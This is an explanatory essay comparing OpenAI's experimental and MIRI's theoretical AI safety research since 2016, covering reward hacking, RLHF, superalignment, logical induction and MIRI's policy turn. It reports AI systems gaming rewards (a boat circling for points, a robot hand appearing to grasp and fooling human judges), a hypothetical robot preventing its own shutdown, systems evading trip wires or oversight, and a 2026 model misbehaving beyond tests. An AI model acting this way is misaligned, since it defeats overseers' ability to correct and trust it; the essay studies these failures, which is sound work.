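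The claim about existing systems is true, but researchers can also stage a future failure in a weak system. Amodei and colleagues suggested doing this with a "delusion box", a test environment in which a system can distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be doing well. An office robot in 2016 was unlikely to do this, but researchers could study a simple program that did it in a simulation.

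Most of the disagreement is about whether the extreme scenarios involve the same problems as those in existing systems. If a superintelligence would hack its reward in much the same way as a simple program does, experiments on simple programs are a good start. But greater ability might bring new kinds of failure, or defeat a remedy that used to work. Amodei and colleagues themselves gave the example of a trip wire, a weakness that designers deliberately leave in a system's reward function so that they can watch for attempts to exploit it. A sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while doing harm in a less obvious way. Tests on weaker systems would then have made the trip wire look more reliable than it was.

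The feedback loop also needs failures that people notice and can recover from. A program can crash a simulated boat thousands of times and do almost no harm, but nobody can learn by trial and error from a disaster that leaves no chance to try again. This limits what experiments can do about the worst cases, though it is also a reason to run as many as possible while failures still do little damage.

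Amodei had read Nick Bostrom and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and found them thought-provoking. He said we might eventually face the extreme scenarios, and he was glad someone was thinking about them. He described his difference with Bostrom and Yudkowsky as "more tactical". On this view, the field can use both kinds of research, and the open question is how many people should do each.

### The boat race

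Less than four months after that interview, OpenAI had a good example in the CoastRunners boat that circled in a lagoon instead of finishing its race. OpenAI had included the game in an internal set of racing games to measure how well its systems learned, not to stage a failure. The boat scored more by circling than it could have by completing the course normally.

Suppose, for example, that finishing the race earns 200 points in all and that circling earns 30 points every 8 seconds. In 120 seconds, the boat can circle 15 times and earn 450 points without finishing the race. Training will therefore favour circling once the boat has discovered it by chance.

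A designer could add a bonus for finishing. In the same example, the bonus would have to exceed 250 points to make finishing the better choice in a 120-second game. In a ten-minute game, circling earns 2,250 points, so the bonus would have to exceed 2,050. A bonus that works in short tests could therefore fail when the system runs for longer. Awarding points for each target only once would be a better fix, but the designer has to know about the lagoon to think of it.

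OpenAI suggested remedies that would not depend on finding every flaw in a reward function. A system could imitate human players, most of whom try to finish the race, or learn from people's judgements of its behaviour. It could also train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, since most racing games reward finishing. OpenAI noted that these remedies could also have problems. For example, a system trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as a minor matter in a setting with much higher stakes.

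Amodei (2017) presented the boat as "Reward Hacking in the Wild", alongside videos on safe exploration and distributional shift, in a set of slides from that January titled *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*. The boat shows that reward hacking can arise by accident in ordinary research, in a system that understands nothing beyond its game. It can't show that more powerful systems will fail in the same way, although reward hacking has since been found in far more capable models.

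### Learning from human preferences

OpenAI and DeepMind, another leading AI laboratory, tested one of OpenAI's remedies, human judgement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems for tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define. Almost anyone can judge a backflip, for example, but it is hard to write a formula that gives a high score to good backflips and to nothing else.

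The method had three parts, which ran at the same time:

- A system tried things out in a game or a simulated robot body.
- A person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one.
- A second model, the reward predictor, learned to assign scores that fitted the person's choices, and the system trained on those scores.

The reward predictor needs a rule to turn choices into scores. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total scores it gives to the two clips. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the probability of a person choosing the first clip is

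P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If the first clip is ahead by one point, it is about 73 per cent, and if it is ahead by three points, about 95 per cent. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Training adjusts the predictor until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The researchers also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person had answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

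| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Mixed, from better than ordinary training to failure |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the game, but changes of background confused it |

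For the robot tasks and Atari games, the researchers hid the true score during training and used it afterwards to measure success. The last three tasks had no built-in score, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves. They also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the resulting backflip worked but was much less elegant than the one trained on less than an hour of human choices.

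The method was cheap because people saw less than 1 per cent of what the system did. Paying them to judge all of it would have cost far too much. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage. The method was progress on scalable oversight, at least for tasks a person can judge in two seconds.

Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) reported in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the experiment, that the system beat human players at ordinary racing in Enduro but failed completely at two other games, Qbert and Breakout. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of Qbert might be confusing to judge.

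The more interesting failures were new cases of reward hacking. When people gave feedback only at the start of training, a system playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly, avoiding defeat but never scoring. It had moved into situations that nobody had judged, where the reward predictor overestimated the reward. Continued feedback helped to prevent this. In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object, and the human judges approved. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick lines to the picture to make depth easier to see.

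The sequence is a good example of Amodei's feedback loop. Researchers proposed the problem of scalable oversight in 2016, tested a method in 2017, found faults in it and repaired them within the same project. But the robot hand shows how much the method depends on people's judgement. The researchers could repair the fault because they could see that the hand was empty.

### From simulated robots to chatbots

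The same method works for text, with people comparing two answers instead of two video clips. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shekhar's tutorial for programmers, *What is Deep RL from Human Preferences?*, traces RLHF to the 2017 experiment and describes it as the technique behind ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who had worked on the experiment at DeepMind, helped apply the method to text. He later moved to OpenAI, where he was involved in developing ChatGPT, its predecessor InstructGPT and the more capable GPT-4, according to the news site OODA Loop.

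This is the best evidence for OpenAI's approach in 2016. Safety researchers developed a method on video games and simulated robots, and much of it carried over to general-purpose systems. Within about five years, it was helping to train systems that none of the researchers could have tested in 2017.

However, commercial success is weaker evidence of safety. A chatbot that gives answers people like is easier to sell, so companies would have had a reason to use RLHF even if it had done nothing to prevent accidents. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that progress on learning from limited feedback would probably be useful regardless of its value for safety. People comparing two answers can also choose a convincing wrong answer over a correct one, much as the judges in 2017 approved of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

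### Whether the five problems describe real accidents

Critics have also criticized the 2016 paper for being too far from real life. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared three of the 2016 paper's five problems with failures of systems that companies had put into use. They concluded that technical faults were seldom the whole cause, and that the earlier paper paid too much attention to what designers intend and too little to companies, users and everyone else affected.

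They discussed Uber's crash in Tempe under safe exploration because Uber was using public roads to improve an unfinished system. They put more weight on the company's neglect of its own safeguards than on its software. They also described a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. The driver could have taken over, but relied too heavily on the system to be ready. In both cases, studying the software alone would not have explained why the last safeguard failed.

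Their example of side effects was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private viewing records. For scalable oversight, they used a cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson. A hospital in Houston spent $62 million on the system over five years. Privacy laws kept it from using patients' records, so it learned from official guidelines and published studies. Results for a new drug in 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, changed the lung cancer guidelines, but Watson did not change its advice. The hospital closed the project before any doctor trusted it with real patients.

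Amodei and colleagues can fairly answer some of this. They limited their paper to accidents and said they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness, security and policy. If Netflix knowingly traded its customers' privacy for better recommendations, that was a bad decision, not an accident in their sense. The Watson case fits their categories quite well, because the system learned from an easily obtained substitute for what mattered and then could not adapt to a change in medicine. Raji and Dobbe also play down the technical side of the Tempe crash, where software designed to anticipate jaywalkers would have left the distracted operator much less to do.

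But the objection exposes a gap in the feedback-loop argument as OpenAI applied it. Researchers who test a system only in video games get no feedback on tired operators, managers who want more test miles, or customers who misunderstand the product. Raji and Dobbe wanted safety research to learn from case studies of real use, which is quite close to Amodei's own principle. Anyone who thinks that progress comes from observing failures should also want to observe those that happen outside the laboratory.

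### OpenAI's bet on superintelligence

By 2023 OpenAI had a widely used product, and it also began research on systems that did not yet exist. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems. Leike, one of its two leaders, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

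OpenAI's reason was that RLHF relies on people's ability to supervise AI, and people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. It concluded that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence", although it had done more than any other company to turn the 2017 RLHF experiment into a product.

OpenAI's superalignment team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and have many copies of it do the work. Along the way, the team would use AI to help people check other AI, search models automatically for bad behaviour and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI thought researchers could study many of these questions on the models of 2023. The team took its goal from research on future systems but kept the experimental approach OpenAI had used in 2016.

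The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its other leader, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, left the company, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about six people familiar with the team's work, it had never received anything near the promised share and managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One of them said that OpenAI had never told the team how to count the 20 per cent, so it could have meant a fifth of the total every year or almost nothing until the fourth year. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

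OpenAI said it would integrate the long-term safety team's work more closely with its research groups, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied to Leike that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and harmony between safety and capabilities. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones.

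The reply used Amodei's idea for a different purpose. In 2016 Amodei had used the feedback loop to argue for more safety research, and he had been glad that others studied the extreme cases. His argument is no reason to refuse computing power to a team that was itself running experiments. Kahn's sources blamed the team's difficulties on budgets and office politics, especially after Sutskever lost his influence by voting to dismiss Altman in November 2023, though one of them said the shortage went back to the beginning. OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised, so the team's end is poor evidence that research on future systems had failed.

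### Learning from use

OpenAI set out its approach more fully in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which Fortune (2025) covered that March. The company said it used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden leap, which people could only practise for by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and so thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. It called its policy of releasing systems and learning from how people use them "iterative deployment".

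If progress is gradual, each lesson needs to hold only until the next model, when researchers can test it again. Amodei's argument lacked this premise, so he had to assume that lessons from very weak systems would apply to very strong ones. OpenAI still warned against relying too much on lessons from earlier models, which it described as useful but not definitive.

The policy also partly addresses Raji and Dobbe's concern, because it involves looking for failures among real users. But a released product can harm its users, unlike a simulated boat that catches fire. A company that earns money from releases also has an interest in believing that they make AI safer. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune, he thought the post tilted OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence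 of immediate danger.

OpenAI has since described a case where it learned from a model's use without releasing it to the public. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI gave some staff access to a model designed to work alone for long periods, and that the model misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, made new tests out of the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole course of work instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. The feedback loop worked as Amodei had hoped, on a far more capable system, but only because OpenAI was watching closely and could still switch the model off.

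The company's safety organisation changed again that summer. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The *Financial Times* then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had closed its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this, telling Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI that improves itself reported to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle these risks subject by subject. Constantin worries that no single team sees all the risks together any more.

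## MIRI's approach in 2016: theory for systems that do not yet exist

OpenAI's method requires a system that researchers can observe, but MIRI was more worried about systems that did not exist yet and thought mathematics was the best way to prepare for them. Its director, Nate Soares, explained why in the January 2016 essay where he compared the border between narrow and general AI to the edge of space.

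### The rocket analogy

Soares imagined people who learn to fly before they have calculus or any science of how planets move, and then decide to land on the Moon. Engineers build a rocket that goes up without exploding, safety engineers add escape systems and life support, and astronomers pick a landing site. The crew will still miss the Moon if nobody can calculate the path, because gravity will bend the course of a rocket pointed straight at the landing site.

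In AI, building the rocket corresponds to making systems more capable, picking the landing site corresponds to deciding what to use a powerful system for, and working out the path corresponds to alignment.

Soares's theorist begins by simplifying the problem, asking at what angle and speed to fire a cannonball so that it stays in orbit around a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere. This sounds out of touch to an engineer whose rockets rarely leave the launch pad, because nobody plans to fire a rocket out of a cannon, and orbiting the Earth isn't the same as going to the Moon.

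The cannonball question has an exact answer. A ball moving at speed v round a circle of radius r accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. For a ball just above the ground, this must equal g, the acceleration due to gravity, so v = √(gr). With g at 9.8 metres per second squared and r at 6.4 million metres, the ball must leave the cannon horizontally at about 7.9 kilometres per second. Air and wind would complicate the calculation, but the same laws of motion govern the trip to the Moon, so someone who can't work out the cannonball's speed isn't ready to plan that trip.

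Soares thought alignment was still at the "what is calculus?" stage. MIRI hoped to find the missing mathematics in agent foundations, its theory of ideal reasoning. One topic was how to reason well without enough time to work out everything that follows from what one knows. Another was how to make decisions when one is part of the world one is acting on, as a robot is. The usual theory treats the player of a board game as separate from the game.

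Soares argued that this theory is for the designers, though he knew it didn't sound much like safety research, since a machine that reasons badly about mathematics seems more useless than dangerous. He compared it to the calculus needed for a Moon mission. Planners who think rockets travel in straight lines will be confident in a path that leads nowhere near the Moon, so the mission needs calculus for planning rather than to help the pilot add up small corrections quickly. The best theories of rational agents in 2016 assumed that an agent instantly knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real machine does, so designers couldn't use those theories to check whether a real machine would do as they intended.

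Soares also proposed a test of progress. Suppose someone had an extremely powerful computer, connected to the internet, with an automated factory and plenty of money. Could they program it to reliably pursue one simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible? He thought that solving this problem would complete a large share of alignment research, because getting a system to reliably pursue any goal is harder than changing the goal afterwards.

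### Calculus or aether

Soares wrote that smarter-than-human AI might be many decades away and might not resemble any existing software, which made it hard to engineer safeguards for it. He argued that abstract results might apply to many possible designs, and that researchers in 2016 could state the problems precisely enough to know when they had made progress. He also doubted that trial and error would supply the right concepts. In the rocket analogy, a civilisation might reach space after enough failed launches, and only then discover that it did not know how to reach a particular destination.

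The premise about unknown designs was reasonable in 2016, but later developments have weakened it. The leading models of 2026 still use deep learning, so researchers who experimented on deep learning in 2016 were studying an early form of the systems that followed. A different design could still replace deep learning, but over the past ten years MIRI's research had less of an advantage than Soares had reason to expect.

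Generality also has a drawback. Every rocket obeys the laws of motion, but a trained neural network may be nothing like an ideal reasoner. If so, a theorem about ideal reasoners won't help much in predicting what the network does. Soares gave an answer to this later in 2016. He thought only a small share of possible designs for advanced AI could ever be aligned, and he wanted theory to influence which designs people built. Instead, companies built very large networks whose workings their own developers can't fully explain.

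The claim about trial and error is harder to judge. Developers have steered chatbots fairly well using human feedback, without a theory of ideal reasoning. That counts against the claim for today's systems, but Soares was writing about systems smarter than the people giving the feedback.

Soares raised the most serious difficulty himself, conceding that it may not be obvious in advance which research programmes are fruitless. With hindsight, anyone can tell the first rocket theorists to invent calculus and study gravity, but the theorists themselves might spend their careers on Aristotle's physics or on the aether, a substance that physicists once thought filled space and carried light.

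Precision doesn't solve this problem, because a proof shows that a theorem follows from its definitions, not that the definitions fit any machine people will build. Theorists can make steady, unambiguous progress on the wrong subject, with no running system whose behaviour might reveal the mistake. The best protection is probably to back several research programmes at once. Soares accepted that MIRI's approach was not the only one, and compared the alternatives to space elevators.

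### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result of 2016 concerns how sure a person should be of a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or disproved.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts uncertainty about whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 with uncertainty about an unseen coin toss. Enough calculation will reveal the digit, but no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin landed.

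Standard probability theory deals well with the coin but not with the digit. By one of its laws, if A implies B, then

P(A) ≤ P(B).

Suppose that B, the claim about the digit, is true. In logic, any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies B. Anyone who obeys the law must then be at least as sure of B as they are that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. The law therefore suits only a reasoner who already knows all of mathematics.

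Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this impossible standard with a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell the share, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. A slow process produces proofs one by one, and the reasoner tries to set good prices long before they arrive.

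Bad prices let traders make money. Suppose the reasoner sets a price of 60 cents for "this program outputs 3" and 60 cents for "this program outputs 4". A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, since the program can't output both. The trader gains at least 20 cents without knowing what the program does. If the reasoner keeps making this mistake with new programs, the trader's profits grow without limit.

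The same goes for statistical patterns. If the reasoner sets a price of 30 cents on each claim that a given very distant digit of π is a 7, a trader can sell shares in all these claims and pay out on about one in ten, for an average gain of 20 cents a share. The trader stops gaining only when the price falls to about 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues' standard, the logical induction criterion, is roughly that no trader with limited losses can make unlimited profits by a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast. (In technical terms, the strategy has to run in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. They also proved that any reasoner who meets it will have many other good qualities:

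- Its beliefs become fully consistent in the limit. The price of every provable statement approaches $1, and that of every disprovable one approaches zero.
- It learns patterns faster than it can check them. MIRI's *New paper*, the September 2016 announcement of the result, gives the example of a mathematician like Ramanujan, whose conjectures are hard to prove but keep turning out to be true. The reasoner comes to give new ones a high probability well before it can verify them.
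- It can hold sensible beliefs about itself. Consider the statement "on day n, my probability for this statement will be below 50 per cent". A low probability would make it true and a high one would make it false. The reasoner's probability settles extremely close to 50 per cent and wobbles unpredictably to either side.

MIRI's researchers already had simple methods for parts of this. One kind learned logical relationships, such as the fact that a program can't output both 3 and 4, and the other learned frequencies, such as one 7 in every ten digits. The two kinds seemed incompatible, and Scott Garrabrant found the market approach while trying to combine them.

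The result impressed people outside MIRI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, called it a major paper, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes it as the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty.

Logical induction's use for safety is much less clear. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, it doesn't make decisions, and most of its good properties are guaranteed only in the very long run, with little indication of how long that is. MIRI hoped it would help with problems such as inferring people's goals from their actions. For example, to avoid concluding that a chess player who blundered wanted to lose, a system needs a model of someone who can't foresee every consequence of a move. But that October, Soares said logical induction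 was one step on a path, not itself a tool for aligning AI.

### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

By then MIRI had also begun to hedge. In July 2016, in a post titled *New paper*, MIRI announced a second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). It planned to split the research team's time about evenly between this agenda and agent foundations.

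Jessica Taylor, who led the new work, explained its assumptions in a talk that year, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She assumed that future AI would in many ways be like a more powerful version of existing machine learning, and that AGI would arrive fairly soon, perhaps within a couple of decades. She also assumed that building AGI for definite tasks, such as curing cancer or building a million houses, was a good idea, and that researchers could already make progress on how to do it. Taylor wasn't confident that all of this was true, but thought it likely enough to deserve about as much attention as the main alternatives. Her guess about machine learning has held up better than Soares's suggestion that advanced AI might not resemble anything that existed.

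To find problems worth studying, Taylor imagined existing systems getting better and better scores and asked what would go wrong. She described six problems and eight lines of research:

| Problem | Example | Proposed research |
|---|---|---|
| People can't judge the system's work | A story-writing system plagiarises | Informed oversight: train it to help people assess what it does |
| The training examples leave a case open | A system that has seen only house cats meets a wild cat | Inductive ambiguity identification: have it notice such cases and ask |
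| Imitating people is hard to check | An imitation differs from human work in ways too subtle for the checker to notice | Robust human imitation: find methods with reliable guarantees |
| The goal concerns the world, but the reward comes from a signal | A sandwich-making robot seizes its reward button | Generalizable environmental goals: make it care about the sandwich itself |
| Pursuing the goal does other damage | The robot stops people from switching it off | Impact measures, mild optimization, and averting instrumental incentives |
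| An odd case technically meets the goal | The robot makes a toxic sandwich | Conservative concepts: exclude unusual cases |

Three lines of research address side effects because a system can cause them even while pursuing a good goal. Suppose the robot has a 99.9 per cent chance of making a sandwich if it just goes and makes one, and most of the remaining risk is that somebody will switch it off. If preventing that would raise its chances to 99.9999 per cent, a system that always prefers the higher probability will prevent it. An impact measure would penalize the robot for preventing the shutdown. Mild optimization would have the robot settle for 99.9 per cent and stop looking for better plans. Averting instrumental incentives means removing the general tendency to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as money, computing power or protection from interference.

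The oversight problem remains even if the overseer is cleverer than the system. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect, so even a fairly weak system could fool a human reader. They discussed Paul Christiano's suggestion that the system submit a report with its work, such as a list of the books a story borrows from. Nobody knew what such a report should contain in general, since it might also have to reveal kinds of cheating the designers had never thought of.

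### A system that knows when to ask

Taylor and colleagues illustrated inductive ambiguity identification by retelling a parable about an army that trained a network to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. The network did remarkably well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy ones, so the network had learned to judge the brightness of the picture.

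A better system would have noticed that its examples fitted more than one rule. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) had already described a learner that does this in *Knows What It Knows*. It keeps a list of every rule that fits the examples so far. If all the rules give the same answer for a new case, it gives that answer. If they disagree, it outputs "don't know", a person supplies the right answer, and it removes from the list every rule that got the case wrong.

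Suppose every American tank in the training pictures was under cloud, on mud and facing left, while every Soviet tank was in sunshine, on dry ground and facing right. The system could identify American tanks by their shape, the direction they face, the cloud or the mud. All four rules fit the pictures, but only the rule about shape is true.

| New picture | Answers from the remaining rules | Correct answer | Rule crossed off |
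|---|---|---|---|
| American tank, sun, mud, facing left | Cloud: Soviet. Shape, mud and direction: American | American | Cloud |
| Soviet tank, cloud, mud, facing right | Mud: American. Shape and direction: Soviet | Soviet | Mud |
| American tank, cloud, dry ground, facing right | Direction: Soviet. Shape: American | American | Direction |

After three questions only the rule about shape remains, and the system labels every later tank correctly. It never needs a fourth question, because each "don't know" removes at least one of the three false rules and correct answers never remove the true one. With n rules, the limit is n − 1 questions. One question could be enough if the picture ruled out all three false rules at once, for example by showing an American tank in sunshine, on dry ground and facing right. The system also makes no mistakes along the way, because it answers only when all the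 remaining rules agree, and the true rule is always among them.

This works only if the true rule is on the list. If we remove the rule about shape and show the system the same American tank in sunshine, on dry ground and facing right, the three remaining rules all give "Soviet", so the system answers "Soviet" and cannot detect that all its rules are wrong. Taylor thought it unrealistic to assume that the list would contain the true rule for a system working in the real world, because the world is too complicated for any list of rules to include an exact description of it.

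Finding the true rule in a list of a million could take 999,999 questions, and efficient methods exist only for simple families of rules, not for neural networks. Unreliable answers slow learning further, because one mistaken answer could eliminate the true rule. Li and colleagues gave a formula for the simplest noisy case, estimating how often a biased coin comes up heads. Under this formula, the learner needs 185 tosses to be 95 per cent sure that the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the true rate.

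Taylor was working on a weaker assumption. Let P(f) be the probability that an ideally informed reasoner would give to a rule f, and Q(f) the probability that the system gives it. She required only that

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

for some fixed number k. If k is 10 and the right probability for a rule is 50 per cent, the system must give it at least 5 per cent. The system can then be badly wrong, as long as it doesn't dismiss the truth altogether. Her early results suggested that a system could avoid catastrophic mistakes on these terms in at least some settings, but the work was unfinished.

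### How the two agendas compare

The inability to recognise an unfamiliar case is also one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that OpenAI researchers helped to write. MIRI published its own comparison of that paper with its two agendas:

| Topic | *Concrete Problems* | MIRI | How close they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Avoiding negative side effects | Impact measures | Nearly the same problem |
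| Unfamiliar inputs | Distributional shift | Inductive ambiguity identification | Nearly the same problem |
| Oversight | Supervising when checking is expensive | Supervising when the work is hard to judge and may be deceptive | Related |
| Misleading rewards | Reward hacking | Goals about the world instead of the reward signal | Roughly related |
| Learning without accidents | Safe exploration | No direct counterpart | OpenAI's side only |
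| Limiting a capable system | No direct counterpart | Mild optimization, conservative concepts, averting instrumental incentives | MIRI only |
| Theory of ideal reasoning | No counterpart | Logical uncertainty, decision theory | MIRI only |

Some of MIRI's topics came out of conversations with Christiano, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Taylor and colleagues considered both that paper and agent foundations valuable, and expected alignment to need applied research as well as theory.

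MIRI said the agendas differed in which long-term problems they started with. *Concrete Problems* started with those that applied most to existing systems, because researchers could connect them to work already under way. Agent foundations started with the problems people understood least, because those would probably take the most work and were most likely to change how researchers saw everything else. The machine-learning agenda fell between the two.

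Taylor and colleagues also wanted a different kind of evidence. An experimenter might be pleased with a new method that halves the number of accidents, but they wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. They were thinking of systems whose smallest mistakes could be catastrophic. Such guarantees would be excessive for a photo-labelling program.

When MIRI took questions from the public in October 2016, somebody asked whether it was competing with OpenAI for talent and whether the two should merge. MIRI replied that it saw OpenAI's people as collaborators and was "really happy" with *Concrete Problems*. It had helped to lead a discussion of safety at an OpenAI event and contributed to OpenAI's software for testing reinforcement learning. It also thought OpenAI was better placed to persuade sceptics that long-term risk was serious, so MIRI could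 do less of that itself.

But MIRI thought OpenAI, like DeepMind, worked mainly on making AI more capable, though with an unusual interest in long-term safety. It worried that another leading laboratory created more chances for conflict and arms races, and that more money for research would bring AGI sooner. This was one reason it was paying more attention to work that would be useful if AGI came soon.

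### What Open Philanthropy made of MIRI's research

The funder Open Philanthropy had welcomed *Concrete Problems* but was less impressed by agent foundations. It found MIRI's research hard to judge, so it asked for five recent results and had four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers assess them. One of its staff, Daniel Dewey, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

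Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. It compared the total output under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, general-purpose models do paid work and original science, so that condition looks likely to be met.

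The four advisers, Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, had a stake in the question because they had all co-written *Concrete Problems* and so had already chosen a different way of working. The outside reviewers had no such stake, but they mostly found the papers unimpressive too, apart from one on how a proof-checking program can reason about itself. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. Soares said he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be to align a system without a principled theory of how it reasons, which is probably the most important point in the dispute.

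MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. This prediction makes the reviews weaker evidence against MIRI, but it also implies that MIRI's work is very hard for any outsider to check. The review was also incomplete, because only Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction, one of the five results, which MIRI hadn't yet written up.

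Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far. Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving it had little to do with MIRI's papers. It thought it might have misjudged the research, few other people were working on these risks, and MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention. It also liked having some people in the field who looked for ways that standard approaches could fail.

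MIRI's work on logical induction later partly changed Open Philanthropy's mind. An outstanding machine-learning researcher, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, reviewed the result very favourably. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) gives this review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. On balance, its advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a better case that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable. A funder can make a grant on that basis while still expecting the research to fail.

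### MIRI's turn from research to policy

MIRI later lost confidence that alignment research would succeed in time. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024), its new chief executive, wrote that the field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI had therefore changed its strategy in 2023. It would push for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI and explain its views to a wide audience. It would also continue some research, probably as its lowest priority.

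Bourgon's verdict covered experiments as well as theory. MIRI had concluded that neither approach would be ready, so it was not conceding that OpenAI had been right in 2016. Soares and Yudkowsky also thought that people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't try to align such systems, and should first find ways to become smarter, for example by running human minds on computers.

MIRI also had a more hopeful reason for the change. Bourgon thought ChatGPT's release had made policymakers and the public much more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported growing pessimism about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hope that governments would agree to stop. A lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision, since in December MIRI (2024) reported just over two years of reserves, more than it usually had when it asked for donations.

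In his rocket essay, Soares had compared work on treaties and international coordination to the diplomacy that keeps a space race from turning into a war. He thought this work was important and was glad other groups were doing it, but he most wanted to see alignment research grow next. By 2025, treaties and coordination had become MIRI's main focus. That November, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example of an international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of AI research. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), donations that had once funded alignment papers now paid for the governance team's work and for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its publicity campaign.

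MIRI has kept to this course in 2026. *Announcing* (2026), an update from June, reports an article in *The Hill* urging the United States to lead a global halt, and six new papers on the technical side of governing AI. MIRI's team had earlier compared four ways the world might govern AI and found that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In October MIRI updated a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI, which is relevant to whether such a halt is possible.

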